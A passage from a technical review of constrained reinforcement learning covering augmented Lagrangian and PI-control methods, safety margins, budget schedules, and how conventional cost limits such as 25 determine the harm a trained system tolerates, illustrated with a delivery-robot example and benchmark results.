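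Dai and colleagues argue that this margin lets the penalty start rising before any violation, which is true only later in training. λ usually starts at or near zero, so the margin has almost no width at first, and the penalty rises little or not at all before the first overshoot, which is often the largest.

### Why a finite penalty is enough

The classic algorithm, called the method of multipliers, repeats two steps.

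1. Find the policy that maximises L_ρ(π, λ) for the current λ.
2. Replace λ by max(0, λ + ρ(C(π) − d)).

The second step sets λ to the effective weight at the policy just found. The standard update needs a separate step size, but here ρ also serves as the step size.

For the delivery robot, the first step gives a speed of 4 + (6 − λ)/(1 + ρ), and the second step divides the error in λ by 1 + ρ. The table starts from λ = 0 and compares these updates with a quadratic penalty alone, which keeps λ at zero.

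| Round | Contacts, ρ = 1 | New λ, ρ = 1 | Contacts, ρ = 9 | New λ, ρ = 9 | Contacts, penalty alone, ρ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.06 | 5.94 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 5.25 | 4.006 | 5.994 | 4.6 |

The quadratic penalty alone leaves the robot 6/(1 + ρ) contacts over budget, just as proportional control without an integral term did. Holding the robot to its budget of 4 contacts takes a weight of 6, but the penalty's weight is zero there. Getting within 0.01 contacts of the budget requires a ρ of 599, and meeting it exactly requires an infinite ρ. With a multiplier, λ supplies the weight of 6, and the quadratic term only has to correct deviations.

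A penalty proportional to the violation can also be exact with a finite coefficient. For the robot, any coefficient of at least 6 is enough. But the penalty's weight jumps from zero to the full coefficient at the limit, and the designer has to pick a coefficient at least as large as the unknown λ*. *CSPO* warns that large coefficients also amplify the noise in the policy's gradients.

Any positive ρ works for the delivery robot because its return curves the right way. In other problems ρ must exceed a threshold. One example is the earlier task of minimising cos x while keeping sin x at or below some level, which no fixed weight could solve. The ordinary Lagrangian curves downward at the solution, so gradient steps move away from it. The quadratic term adds upward curvature, which makes the solution a local minimum once ρ exceeds 1/cos³x, evaluated at the solution. This threshold is about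 1.5 for a level of 0.5 and about 12 for a level of 0.9. Dai and colleagues prove that a finite threshold also exists for their policy updates, but computing it generally requires knowing the solution.

### The equivalence with PI control

Suppose the delivery robot learns gradually, at a rate a, while λ changes at a separate rate b. Its speed then follows

x′ = a(10 − x − λ − ρ(x − 4)),

and its excess y = x − 4 satisfies

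y″ + a(1 + ρ)y′ + aby = 0.

This is the equation for proportional-integral (PI) control, with ρ as the proportional gain and b as the integral gain. With ρ = 1 and both rates at 0.1, a round-by-round simulation peaks at 6.25 contacts in round 14, as it did with a proportional gain of 1.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove a general version of this in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*. They use the unsmoothed PI rule described earlier, in which the proportional gain, here called ω, multiplies the latest change in the violation. For equality constraints, this rule on the ordinary Lagrangian produces the same sequence of policies as gradient steps on the augmented one, provided that ω equals ρ, both stay constant, and the multipliers start at suitably matched values. The result also covers Adam and other first-order optimisers, because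 both methods give the optimiser the same gradients.

The theorem is weaker for a cost budget, because a budget is an inequality constraint. The two methods apply the floor at zero in different places, so their policies differ during training. In the delivery simulation, the PI rule with ω = 1 starts to raise λ in the second round, when the robot is still far below its budget but its contacts are rising, and the cost peaks at 5.05 instead of 6.25. A local equivalence still holds: if every constraint that holds exactly at its limit has a positive multiplier, then any solution that attracts one method from nearby also attracts the other.

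This gives PI control a theoretical basis it had lacked. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that, with a large enough ω and small enough step sizes, PI control can converge to every well-behaved local solution of the constrained problem, including ones the standard update cannot reach. They also prove that oscillation around such a solution stops once ω passes a finite threshold, which is 1 for the delivery robot with equal learning rates. They prove convergence from any starting point only for convex objectives with linear equality constraints.

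The equivalence also requires exactly one first-order policy step per multiplier update. With several steps, only the first follows the augmented Lagrangian, because the PI rule keeps the weight on cost fixed between multiplier updates, while the augmented Lagrangian adjusts it as the cost changes. This difference can determine whether training is stable. If the delivery robot re-optimised fully in every round, PI control with gains of 1 and 0.1 would make its contacts swing above and below the budget, with each swing about 5 per cent larger than the last until speed or λ reached its limit. Under the augmented Lagrangian with the same settings, the excess would shrink by 5 per cent per round without swinging.

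PPO takes many gradient steps on each batch of episodes, so the theorem does not cover most PID-controlled training. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in these cases and for second-order methods, which use the curvature of the objective as well as its gradient.

### Augmented proximal policy optimisation

Dai and colleagues combined the augmented Lagrangian with PPO in an algorithm called APPO. After collecting a batch, APPO uses the cost advantages to estimate how each gradient step has changed the expected cost, so the penalty can adjust while the policy is still training on that batch.

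APPO also adjusts ρ. Dai and colleagues estimate that the violation near the solution is (λ* − λ)/ρ, which suggests raising ρ when violations persist. The algorithm multiplies ρ by a fixed factor whenever the deviation from the budget exceeds 1/ρ, where the deviation includes unused budget up to λ/ρ. After each increase, a smaller deviation is enough to trigger the next one, and the algorithm never lowers ρ. Noise in the measured cost could therefore raise ρ even if the true cost is on target.

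The experiments compared APPO with a standard primal-dual method, PID control and several other methods on eight tasks. The table gives returns for six of the tasks, along with APPO's cost and its 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Task | Cost limit | Standard multiplier | PID | APPO | APPO's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 25 | 16.2 | 11.3 | 23.6 | 24.3 ± 19.7 |
| CarGoal | 25 | 28.1 | 15.5 | 28.1 | 18.5 ± 25.0 |
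| PointButton | 25 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.6 | 20.4 ± 25.1 |
| CarButton | 25 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 23.9 ± 52.3 |
| Ant, running | 103.12 | 997.5 | 1,038.6 | 1,062.9 | 102.2 ± 6.6 |
| Humanoid, running | 20.14 | 4,953.5 | 4,989.8 | 4,989.2 | 18.8 ± 2.7 |

Among methods whose average cost met the limit, APPO had the highest return on seven of the eight tasks, counting a tie on CarGoal. PID control had a slightly higher return on Humanoid. But the cost intervals are very wide on the four navigation tasks, and an average of 23.9 ± 52.3 is poor evidence that a method respects a limit of 25.

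The gap between APPO and PID control on PointGoal is surprising if the two methods are nearly equivalent. PPO's repeated gradient steps could explain it. Tuning could too, since the proportional gain and ρ may not have matched and PID control also has a derivative term.

### A multiplier for every state

Zhang and colleagues apply the augmented Lagrangian to a network that outputs a separate multiplier λ(x) for each state x. Let F(x) be the discounted number of future unsafe steps from x. After each policy update, λ(x) should move to the target max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)).

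Earlier methods updated the network's parameters by gradient ascent on the violations. The resulting change in λ(x) also depends on the network's gradients at x and on what it learns at neighbouring states, so the step size is a poor guide to how far λ(x) moves. Zhang and colleagues compute target values of λ(x) for a batch of states and train the network to predict them by regression. They combine this framework, ALaM, with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience and encourages varied actions.

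Underestimating the cost is dangerous here because a state that looks safe gets no penalty. The algorithm therefore trains two networks to predict future cost and uses the higher prediction. To keep penalties from growing too large, it raises ρ by only 1 per cent at a time when violations are too large, caps ρ at 5, and updates the multiplier network only once every 200 policy steps.

The experiments covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five runs each, and every multiplier method used SAC, which makes the comparison fairer than most. After each task's results were scaled to a common range, ALaM had the best combination of return and cost. PID control and a version of APPO adapted to SAC partly reduced the oscillations, but often lowered return. A variant of ALaM that kept the quadratic penalty but replaced the regression with gradient ascent oscillated more than the full method, so the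 regression reduces oscillation more than the penalty does alone.

The learned multipliers also made physical sense. They rose with the robot's speed around an obstacle, because a faster robot needs more room to brake, and fell with speed inside the obstacle, because a faster robot leaves sooner.

In theory, the constraint requires F(x) to be zero or less, which allows no unsafe steps. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues relaxed this limit to 0.1 to keep the policies from becoming too cautious. This reintroduces a small cost budget. With a discount factor of 0.99, it permits one unsafe step that is certain to happen, if that step is about 230 steps ahead. The experiments also differ from the setting of their convergence proof, which assumes that the networks represent everything exactly and that the return is concave and the cost convex in the policy. The example of the two streets showed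 that this second assumption need not hold.

### A guarantee for the final policy

The augmented Lagrangian can also make the last iterate converge, without the entropy bonus or the extra λ² term that earlier methods needed. For the delivery robot with speeds 0, 4 and 10 and a budget of 7 contacts, the ordinary Lagrangian at λ = 3 has the same value at speeds 4 and 10, and training alternated between them. The quadratic term removes this tie by penalising any average other than 7. Starting from λ = 2 with ρ = 0.5, the robot first drives at speed 10 on five trips in six and at speed 4 on the rest, which averages 9 contacts. The update raises λ to exactly 3, and from then on the robot picks speeds 4 and 10 half the time each.

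Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, prove a general result of this kind. In round t, their algorithm looks for a policy whose value of L_ρ is within about 1/t² of the maximum. It then updates λ by half the usual step:

λ ← λ + (ρ/2) max(C(π) − d, −λ/ρ).

The second term in the maximum prevents any update from reducing the multiplier λ by more than half, so a single round far under budget does not remove the penalty.

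The proof rewrites the problem in terms of the occupancy measure. Return and cost are linear in this measure, and the augmented objective is concave. Standard theory then bounds the final policy's shortfall in return and its constraint violation by a multiple of 1/√T after T rounds, so getting both within ε takes about 1/ε² rounds.

Each round is a harder learning problem than usual because the policy trains on reward minus the effective weight times cost, and that weight changes whenever the policy's total cost changes. Methods that rely on a fixed reward, such as those based on the Bellman equation, don't apply directly. Lu and colleagues show that a projected form of policy gradient still reaches an error of order 1/K after K steps. Round t then needs about t² steps, all T rounds together need about T³, and the total grows as 1/ε⁶. This matches the bound for the regularised method of Ding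 and colleagues, but the fastest methods in the earlier comparison have better bounds.

The guarantee assumes that an episode can begin in any state, and the bound worsens quickly if some starting states are rare. The guarantee covers finite problems with exact policies, and also policies built from fixed features if those features can represent each update almost perfectly. Lu and colleagues name the dependence on starting states and the dependence on features as their main limitations.

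On a small grid world, their method approached the optimum smoothly while a standard primal-dual method oscillated. With policies built from 60 features, it converged again, but so did PPO-Lagrangian, which has no convergence guarantee. On Safety-Gymnasium with neural networks, they describe the method as comparable to PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, so the theoretical advantage has not yet produced better performance there.

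### Penalties that are too strong

A larger ρ damps oscillation and makes more solutions reachable, but a very large ρ makes the objective ill-conditioned, meaning far steeper in some directions than in others. The delivery robot's objective has a curvature of 1 + ρ in its speed, so with a policy learning rate of 0.1 the gradient steps diverge once ρ passes about 19. A smaller learning rate prevents this but slows the learning of everything else. Suppose the robot also has to learn a route that affects its return but not its contacts. At ρ = 99, the learning rate would have to be below 0.02 for the speed to converge, and the route would then need at least 50 rounds to get about two thirds of the way to its best value.

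Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that PI control has the same problem when ω grows. They suggest borrowing the schedules that augmented Lagrangian methods use for ρ, such as raising it only when violations stop shrinking. They show on a small synthetic problem that such a schedule can stabilise PI control.

*CSPO* raises a different objection, that ρ sets both the strength of the immediate correction and the step size of the multiplier in the classic algorithm. When training is noisy and the policy changes slowly, a ρ large enough to correct violations quickly can also make λ grow too fast. In the delivery simulation with ρ = 1 in both roles, λ climbs to 8 before returning towards 6, and the contacts fall to 3.6. With a separate multiplier rate of 0.1, λ approaches 6 from below and the contacts never fall below the budget, but their first peak is higher, at 6.25 instead of 5.3.

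### Constraint-sensitive policy optimisation

*CSPO* proposes constraint-sensitive policy optimisation, which gives λ its own learning rate and sets the strength of the quadratic penalty from the slope of the cost. Let g be the excess cost and ∇g its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. If the cost were linear, the shortest parameter change that returns the cost to the budget would have length g/‖∇g‖. A small step is therefore enough where the cost is steep, and a large one would overshoot, but a small step achieves little where the cost is flat.

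The algorithm aims to remove a fraction α of the violation, between 0 and 1, and adds the penalty

(α/2) max(0, g)²/‖∇g‖²

to the usual Lagrangian. The effective weight on cost becomes λ + αg/‖∇g‖² when the policy is over budget, and λ otherwise. The penalty therefore gives up the early start of the augmented Lagrangian. In return, it vanishes at every policy within budget, so the constrained solutions stay the same.

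Dividing by the squared gradient also keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the cost. If a second sensor doubled the count of the delivery robot's contacts, a penalty with a fixed ρ would push four times as hard on the robot's speed, while this one would push as hard as before. However, it does not adapt to the scale of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the correction unchanged, which makes it ten times weaker relative to the rewards.

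The correction is too weak to enforce a budget by itself. With α = 0.3 and λ still at zero, it would hold the delivery robot at 8.6 contacts, and λ would have to increase to bring the count down to the budget. The paper guarantees only that a small enough gradient step reduces any violation above a threshold proportional to 1/α. Smaller violations may also shrink, but this is not guaranteed.

The experiments used nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs per method. They used α = 0.3 for navigation tasks and α = 0.85 for locomotion tasks. The table shows final returns for five of the tasks, with average costs in brackets.

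| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.8 (23.7) | 23.1 (24.3) | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) |
| PointButton | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.0 (25.2) | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) |
| Ant | 3,232 (24.5) | 2,961 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) |
| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 1,230 (23.6) | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,771 (23.1) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) |

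Most of the gains over APPO are modest, and on HalfCheetah PID control did much better than either the new algorithm or APPO. The improvement is clearer during training, when the new algorithm recorded fewer violations than APPO on all nine tasks, with 66 against 116 on PointGoal and 13 against 129 on Hopper. It also returned to the budget faster than PPO-Lagrangian on every task, taking an average of 3.1 epochs instead of 7.1 on PointGoal and 5.2 instead of 14.0 on Ant. APPO recovered faster still on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah.

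*CSPO* attributes its lead over APPO to the scaling by the cost gradient. The two algorithms also differ in when the penalty starts and how strong it is, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scaling. It also does not test the objection about the double role of ρ, because APPO's listed settings include a multiplier learning rate of 0.035 as well as a penalty factor of 0.2.

The scaling depends on an estimate of the cost gradient, which is noisy when unsafe events are rare, and an estimate near zero would make the correction very large. The working version therefore limits the scaling factor and averages it over time. The designer also has to choose α. An automatic rule that sets α to the violation as a fraction of the budget, up to a maximum of 1, controlled cost about as well as a tuned value but did not consistently raise the return.

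## Violations during training, safety margins and budget schedules

A budget usually applies to the policy that training produces, but the policies tried along the way can exceed it many times. In a simulator, the delivery robot's extra contacts waste computing time at worst, but in a working warehouse each one is a collision with a real person or object, which a good final policy does not undo. Ray and colleagues expected more training to move into the real world, because simulators would struggle to reproduce complexities such as people's interactions with AI systems.

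The multiplier method gives little protection during training. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) lists PID control among the methods that do not ensure safety during learning. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) states that methods for expected-cost constraints usually do poorly on safety while they learn, even if they perform well afterwards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that physical systems often still need separate safeguards during training.

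### Counting violations

Ray and colleagues measured the cost rate, which is the total cost in training divided by the number of steps. Multiplying this rate by the episode length gives the average cost of a training episode, which can be compared with the budget. Stooke and colleagues instead summed the excess over the budget, without letting costs below the budget offset it. Zhang and colleagues reported the share of episodes that exceeded the limit in their disturbance rejection experiments.

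Suppose four delivery robots each train for 1,000 episodes under a budget of 4 contacts, and all of them finish at exactly 4.

| Contacts per episode during training | Average | Summed excess | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 throughout | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 8 in turn for 900 episodes, then 4 | 4.0 | 1,800 | 450 |
| 10 for 100 episodes, then 4 | 4.6 | 600 | 100 |
| 5 for 600 episodes, then 4 | 4.6 | 600 | 600 |

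The first two robots have the same average, and the last two have the same summed excess. Ray and colleagues prefer the average because equal amounts of cost typically carry equal risk, whether they fall above or below the limit. They concede that the average hides oscillation, and that a much longer run can make a bad start barely visible in it. If the third robot trained for 10,000 episodes, its average would fall from 4.6 to 4.06, although its early contacts would have done the same damage.

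The measured excess also depends on whether one averages costs over episodes before computing it. If contacts occur independently, a policy that averages exactly 4 contacts per episode exceeds 4 in about 37 per cent of episodes. Over 1,000 episodes, its total excess would be about 780 if computed episode by episode, but zero if computed from the policy's expected cost.

The cost at the end of training can be within the limit even if it exceeded the limit earlier. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), the cost on a task with a four-legged robot was zero after 100,000 interactions, exceeded the limit between 700,000 and 900,000, and then fell below it again. The same paper attributes the near-zero costs of two rival methods to robots that had not yet learned to move quickly. A low count of violations is therefore informative only alongside the return, since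 a robot that never moves would have no violations.

### Training against a tighter limit

One way to keep a policy within a budget of d is to train it against d − κ, where κ is a safety margin. The margin is easy to choose when the error is known beforehand. For example, the regularised method described earlier left the robot at 4.29 contacts with a budget of 4, and a training limit of 3.7 would bring it to 4.

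*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) derives a margin for cases where the error is unknown. The algorithm averages the occupancy measures it visits over T updates and returns the corresponding policy. Without a margin, the bounds on the policy's shortfall in return and on its constraint violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√T. The margin κ shrinks at the same rate but stays large enough to offset the error, so the returned policy has zero expected violation.

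The margin κ lowers the best return. Let φ be the slack of some policy that is strictly within budget. Using that policy in a fraction κ/φ of episodes and the best policy for the original budget in the rest meets the tighter limit, so the best return falls by at most κ/φ times the largest possible return. For the delivery robot, parking has a slack of 4, so with a margin of 0.5 it could park on one trip in eight and earn 28. Driving at speed 3.5 earns 28.9, compared with 32 without the margin.

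The number of samples needed to come within ε of the best return grows as 1/ε², the same rate as without a margin. In the best earlier result with zero violation, it grew as 1/ε⁵, so halving ε required 32 times as many samples instead of four times as many.

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a known slack φ, and a generative model, which supplies the next state for any state and action the algorithm requests. This is in effect a simulator, so the theory best fits settings where violations during training matter least. The theory also gives no guarantees about the policies visited during training. The theorem leaves a constant in κ unspecified, and Bai and colleagues set it to 0.02 in a test on a small queueing problem. Averaged over 200 runs, the constraints were comfortably satisfied, and the rewards were similar with and without the margin.

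Because the guarantee holds only in expectation, one run can end over budget if others end below it. A designer who will deploy the policy from a single run needs to know how much runs vary. Suppose that training with a limit of 25 produces final costs that are normally distributed around 25 with a standard deviation of 5. About half of the runs would end over the limit, and keeping 95 per cent of them within it would take a training limit of about 17. But the standard deviation has to be estimated from repeated runs, and an estimate of 5 from five runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 3 to 14. Doing those runs in the real world also causes the harm that the margin was meant to prevent.

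### Margins for uncertain estimates

A more recent method computes its margin from a single batch of data. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, train in thousands of simulated environments at once and update so frequently that often no episode has finished. They start groups of environments at different points in the episode and add up the costs of the short segments to estimate the cost of a whole episode. They require this estimate plus two margins to stay within the limit.

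One margin covers the fact that older policies influenced where each segment began. The other covers sampling error:

β = √(2S² log(2/δ)/E) + 7R log(2/δ)/(3(E − 1)).

Here E is the number of environments, S² is the variance of their estimates, R is the largest possible estimate, and δ is the accepted chance of error. For example, episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step give R = 1,000. If S is 100 and δ is 5 per cent, β is about 6 with 4,096 environments, which reduces a budget of 25 to about 19. With 1,024 environments, β is about 17, which reduces the same budget to about 8.

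If the margin for the influence of older policies is large enough, a policy that meets the condition is within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a policy, or that a second run will end at the same cost. The multiplier can oscillate under a tighter limit as it does under the original one.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) attributes many training violations to cost estimates that are too low. Its method stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost near them, which works like a safety margin that is larger where the agent has already encountered unsafe states.

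Margins can protect the training period itself if the designer knows more at the start. A method by As and colleagues starts with a set of policies known to be safe and learns a model of the environment that measures its own uncertainty. It adds a policy only if it is close enough to a safe policy whose cost, plus a margin for the difference between the two policies, would stay within budget under every plausible model. The margin shrinks as the model improves. Wachi and colleagues apply a similar test to each action and use an emergency stop when no action passes. Both guarantees require accurate uncertainty estimates, and an emergency stop may be unavailable or dangerous in some settings.

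### Starting with a small budget

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) introduced Simmer, which starts training with a small budget and raises it to the required one. Like *Saute RL*, it adds the remaining budget to the agent's observations. Sootla and colleagues had noticed that lower budgets usually produced smaller early bursts of cost.

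The delivery robot shows the same effect. With both learning rates at 0.1, the standard update peaks at 7.3 contacts under a budget of 4, but at 5.9 under a budget of 1. If the budget then rises by one contact at a time, with a pause between increases for the cost to settle, the last step overshoots only to about 4.2. The excess over 4 contacts, summed over training, falls from about 72 to 27, because λ can build up while the cost is above the temporary limit but still below the real one. While the budget is 1, the robot earns a return of 9.5 instead of 32.

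In Safety Gym, Sootla and colleagues combined Simmer with PID control and raised the budget every 200 epochs, from 10 to 15, 20 and then 25. Each epoch was 53,248 steps. The table compares this schedule with PID control under a fixed budget of 25, with five runs of each. Each cell gives the scheduled result first, and the last column converts the cost rate to cost per 1,000-step episode.

| Task | Final return | Final cost | Average cost over training |
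|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.2 / 26.2 | 24.6 / 25.6 | 17.7 / 25.1 |
| PointButton1 | 10.4 / 10.5 | 24.4 / 24.0 | 18.3 / 25.6 |
| PointPush1 | 10.3 / 10.5 | 25.9 / 23.6 | 17.7 / 22.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 24.0 / 27.5 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 17.8 / 25.5 |
| CarButton1 | 1.9 / 1.1 | 26.0 / 25.0 | 18.1 / 25.5 |
| CarPush1 | 8.0 / 6.7 | 17.6 / 19.4 | 14.4 / 20.1 |

The final costs are similar, but the schedule lowered the average cost on every task. Most of this reduction follows from the limits themselves, since a run that spent equal time at each of the four limits and met them exactly would average 17.5, close to the results on five of the six tasks. The robots behaved unsafely less often, which would matter in the real world, but the cost rate does not show whether they spent less time above 25. The fixed-budget runs also did not observe their remaining budget and used a different proportional gain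 on three tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the budget.

A fixed schedule does not adjust to the measured cost, so Sootla and colleagues also designed two controllers for the budget. PI Simmer compares the measured cost with a planned sequence of budgets and adjusts the actual budget using proportional and integral terms, with a limit on the change per epoch. Q Simmer learns by trial and error when to move up or down a list of budgets. It receives a reward for lowering the budget when costs are too high and for raising it when they are well below the limit.

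Sootla and colleagues tested both controllers on a simple pendulum task in which every episode had to stay within budget. After an initial burst of violations, both had fewer violating episodes than the same algorithm with a fixed budget. PI Simmer did better, although it had the advantage of a planned schedule. For constraints on the average cost, they suggest that the controllers may be unnecessary, because adding the remaining budget to the observations was enough to nearly eliminate violations on the pendulum. They acknowledge that Simmer needs more samples, since it learns a series of policies, and that a lower starting budget reduces the initial burst without removing it.

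### When a tight start prevents learning

Simmer assumes the agent can solve the task at every budget in the schedule. A delivery robot that starts with a budget of zero can only park, so it learns nothing about delivering parcels. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) points out that training on the final budget from the start may give no useful learning signal. For instance, a language model that needs 500 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem would never earn a reward if only answers within 100 tokens counted. The paper's method picks the budget closest to the target at which the agent still earns enough reward to learn from.

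*Safety Modulation* (2025) starts with a cost limit above the required one and lowers it in equal steps. With a required limit of 25 and a starting factor of 2, the limit would begin at 50 and reach 37.5 halfway through the schedule. The paper argues that early cost predictions are unreliable and may penalize the agent too heavily, and that an agent that settles early in a safe region may never learn the task well. Zhang and colleagues' moving target also permits violations early in training if the first policy is over budget. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* draws a random budget for each training history, so that the data include examples of how to behave when little budget is available.

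There seems to be no survey of how common margins and schedules were in 2025 and 2026. These papers show that researchers still used both, though three of the recent schedules can start looser than the final budget, the opposite of Simmer. Benchmarks can still use a single fixed limit, as Tomilin and colleagues do. A loose start is reasonable in a simulator, where early violations do little harm and a policy that never learns the task is useless. On a real robot, a loose start would permit the most harm when the policy is least competent, but a tight start might prevent the robot from learning its task.

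## How an arbitrary budget fixes the harm a system tolerates

Controllers, quadratic penalties, margins and schedules all help training reach the budget with fewer violations on the way. The better they work, the more closely the finished system's harm matches a number someone chose beforehand. The argument that this should worry us has four steps.

1. If more harm buys more return, the best policy within a budget uses all of it.
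2. A working multiplier leads training to that policy. It pushes the cost down when it is above d, and lets it rise when it is below d.
3. People often choose d by convention.
4. In those cases, the convention determines how much harm the trained system causes.

Step 1 restates the earlier result that any unused budget is lost return where the frontier is still rising at d. Step 2 is easier to overlook because a safety constraint sounds as if it can only reduce harm. Suppose a designer has trained the delivery robot with a fixed penalty of 8, so it makes 2 contacts per trip and earns 18. The designer then switches to a multiplier that starts at 8, with a budget of 4 and a step size of 0.5. In the idealised loop, λ falls to 7, 6.5 and 6.25 over the next three rounds, and the contacts rise to 3, 3.5 and 3.75. The method is working correctly, yet the new constraint has almost doubled the number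 of contacts.

Step 2 does not need the assumption that harm increases return. The standard update leaves λ unchanged only when the cost equals the budget d, or when λ is zero and the cost is at or below d. The cost can therefore settle below d only if the policy would stay there with no penalty. Otherwise λ keeps falling until the cost is back at d, whether or not the extra cost increases return.

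Step 3 is a claim about what researchers do in practice. The clearest example is the cost limit of 25, which they have copied since 2019 without stating a reason.

### A test on eight tasks

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how return and cost respond to the penalty weight. Their revision of March 2026 covers eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, a simple robot drives in circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. In the other four, the Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant robots must run fast without exceeding a speed limit.

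For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between about 0.1 and 10. They then set two cost limits per task and compared three methods at each: the fixed multiplier that should meet the limit based on the first runs, the standard update, and PID control. They ran each configuration ten times, for a total of 2,480 training runs. The reported figures are averages over the last 5 per cent of training.

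Plotting return against cost for the 25 fixed multipliers gives an estimate of each task's frontier. On PointCircle1, return climbs steeply until the cost reaches about 20 and then levels off. On PointButton1, the slope is roughly constant. On Hopper, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again after that. A true frontier is concave, so Hopper's shape probably reflects the policies PPO was able to learn.

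Spoor and colleagues conclude that how restrictive a limit is depends on the slope of the frontier at that limit rather than on the limit's numerical value. This is right within a task. They also find the speed tasks more restrictive than the navigation tasks because their slopes are steeper, but they attribute the difference to the scales of return and cost, so the difference is weak evidence about safety.

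They recommend testing algorithms at several limits per task, with at least one where the frontier is steep and one where it is flatter.

| Task | Recommended limits |
|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 20, 150 |
| PointGoal1 | 15, 40 |
| PointButton1 | 50, 150 |
| PointPush1 | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant | 5, 400 |

These limits suit a benchmark better than a universal 25, but they come from the return curve and reflect acceptable harm no better than 25 does. A limit of 400 lets a robot break the speed limit on 40 per cent of the steps in a 1,000-step episode. Even a clear bend in a frontier only marks the point where allowing more harm stops adding much return. The PointButton1 curve has no bend, so it provides no basis for choosing 50 over 25 or 100.

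The next table supports step 2 with results from the standard update on the speed tasks, at limits of 25 and 400.

| Task | Cost, limit 25 | Cost, limit 400 | Return, limit 25 | Return, limit 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 24.5 | 357.8 | 1,683 | 1,683 |
| Walker2d | 22.6 | 381.7 | 3,128 | 3,400 |
| HalfCheetah | 22.3 | 315.4 | 2,746 | 2,940 |
| Ant | 27.8 | 323.5 | 3,387 | 2,727 |

Raising the cost limit 16-fold increased speeding by a factor of 12 to 17. The return rose by less than 10 per cent on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, stayed the same on Hopper and fell on Ant. These small differences may be noise, because returns at the higher limit varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of over 1,000 on Ant. The differences in speeding are far too large to be noise. On Hopper, the robot broke the speed limit on more than 300 extra steps per episode without any increase in return.

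Fixed multipliers meant to produce a cost of 25 on the speed tasks produced costs of 6.3, 3.0, 4.8 and 0.5. A fixed multiplier cannot correct such a miss, whereas the standard update raised the cost to roughly the limit. On Walker2d, the additional harm under the standard update came with 17 per cent more return. On HalfCheetah, the fixed multiplier achieved a return of 2,862 at a cost of 4.8, slightly higher than the standard update's return at a cost of 22.3. On Ant, however, the fixed multiplier's average return was negative, so its low cost there does not count in its favour.

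PID control did not always bring the cost down to the limit. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, it ended with an average cost of 27.5, compared with 9.1 for the standard update. This is very weak evidence about PID control in general, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and no derivative term. The standard update used a step size of 0.035, which is 350 times the integral gain.

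The cost stayed high because PID control raised λ too slowly. On this task, λ started at 1, while the fixed multiplier chosen for a limit of 10 was 4.67. If λ changes once per 20,000-step epoch, the run has 1,750 updates. With a gain of 0.0001, raising λ by 3.67 requires violations that add up to 36,700, or an average of about 21 per epoch. The standard update requires a total of only about 105. On the same task and with the same rescaling of gradients, Stooke and colleagues used a proportional gain 1,000 times as large and an integral gain ten times as large. At a limit of 25 on the speed tasks, the fixed multipliers were between 1.1 and 1.7, so PID control started close to the right value and its slowness mattered less.

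The conclusions also changed between versions. In October 2025, Spoor and colleagues tested four navigation tasks with a single limit of 25. They reported that automatic updates could match and sometimes beat the best fixed multiplier, and that PID control could reduce oscillation but needed careful tuning. The later version emphasizes the choice of limit more, because no method did best throughout. Among methods that met the limit on Hopper, the standard update had the highest return at 25 and PID control had the highest at 400. On Ant, PID control was best at 25 and the standard update at 400. The choice of a conventional limit can therefore affect which algorithm looks best, as well as how much harm that algorithm does.

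### Visible budgets, benchmarks and slack

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a budget is at least a visible number that people can dispute. The limit of 25 has been visible for years, but visibility helps only if someone asks where the number came from. A budget also does not specify, as a penalty does, how much return the system gives up to avoid one more unit of harm. Publishing the frontier around the chosen budget would show both the limit and this trade-off. People could then argue about whether 17 per cent more return on Walker2d justifies 20 more steps of speeding per episode.

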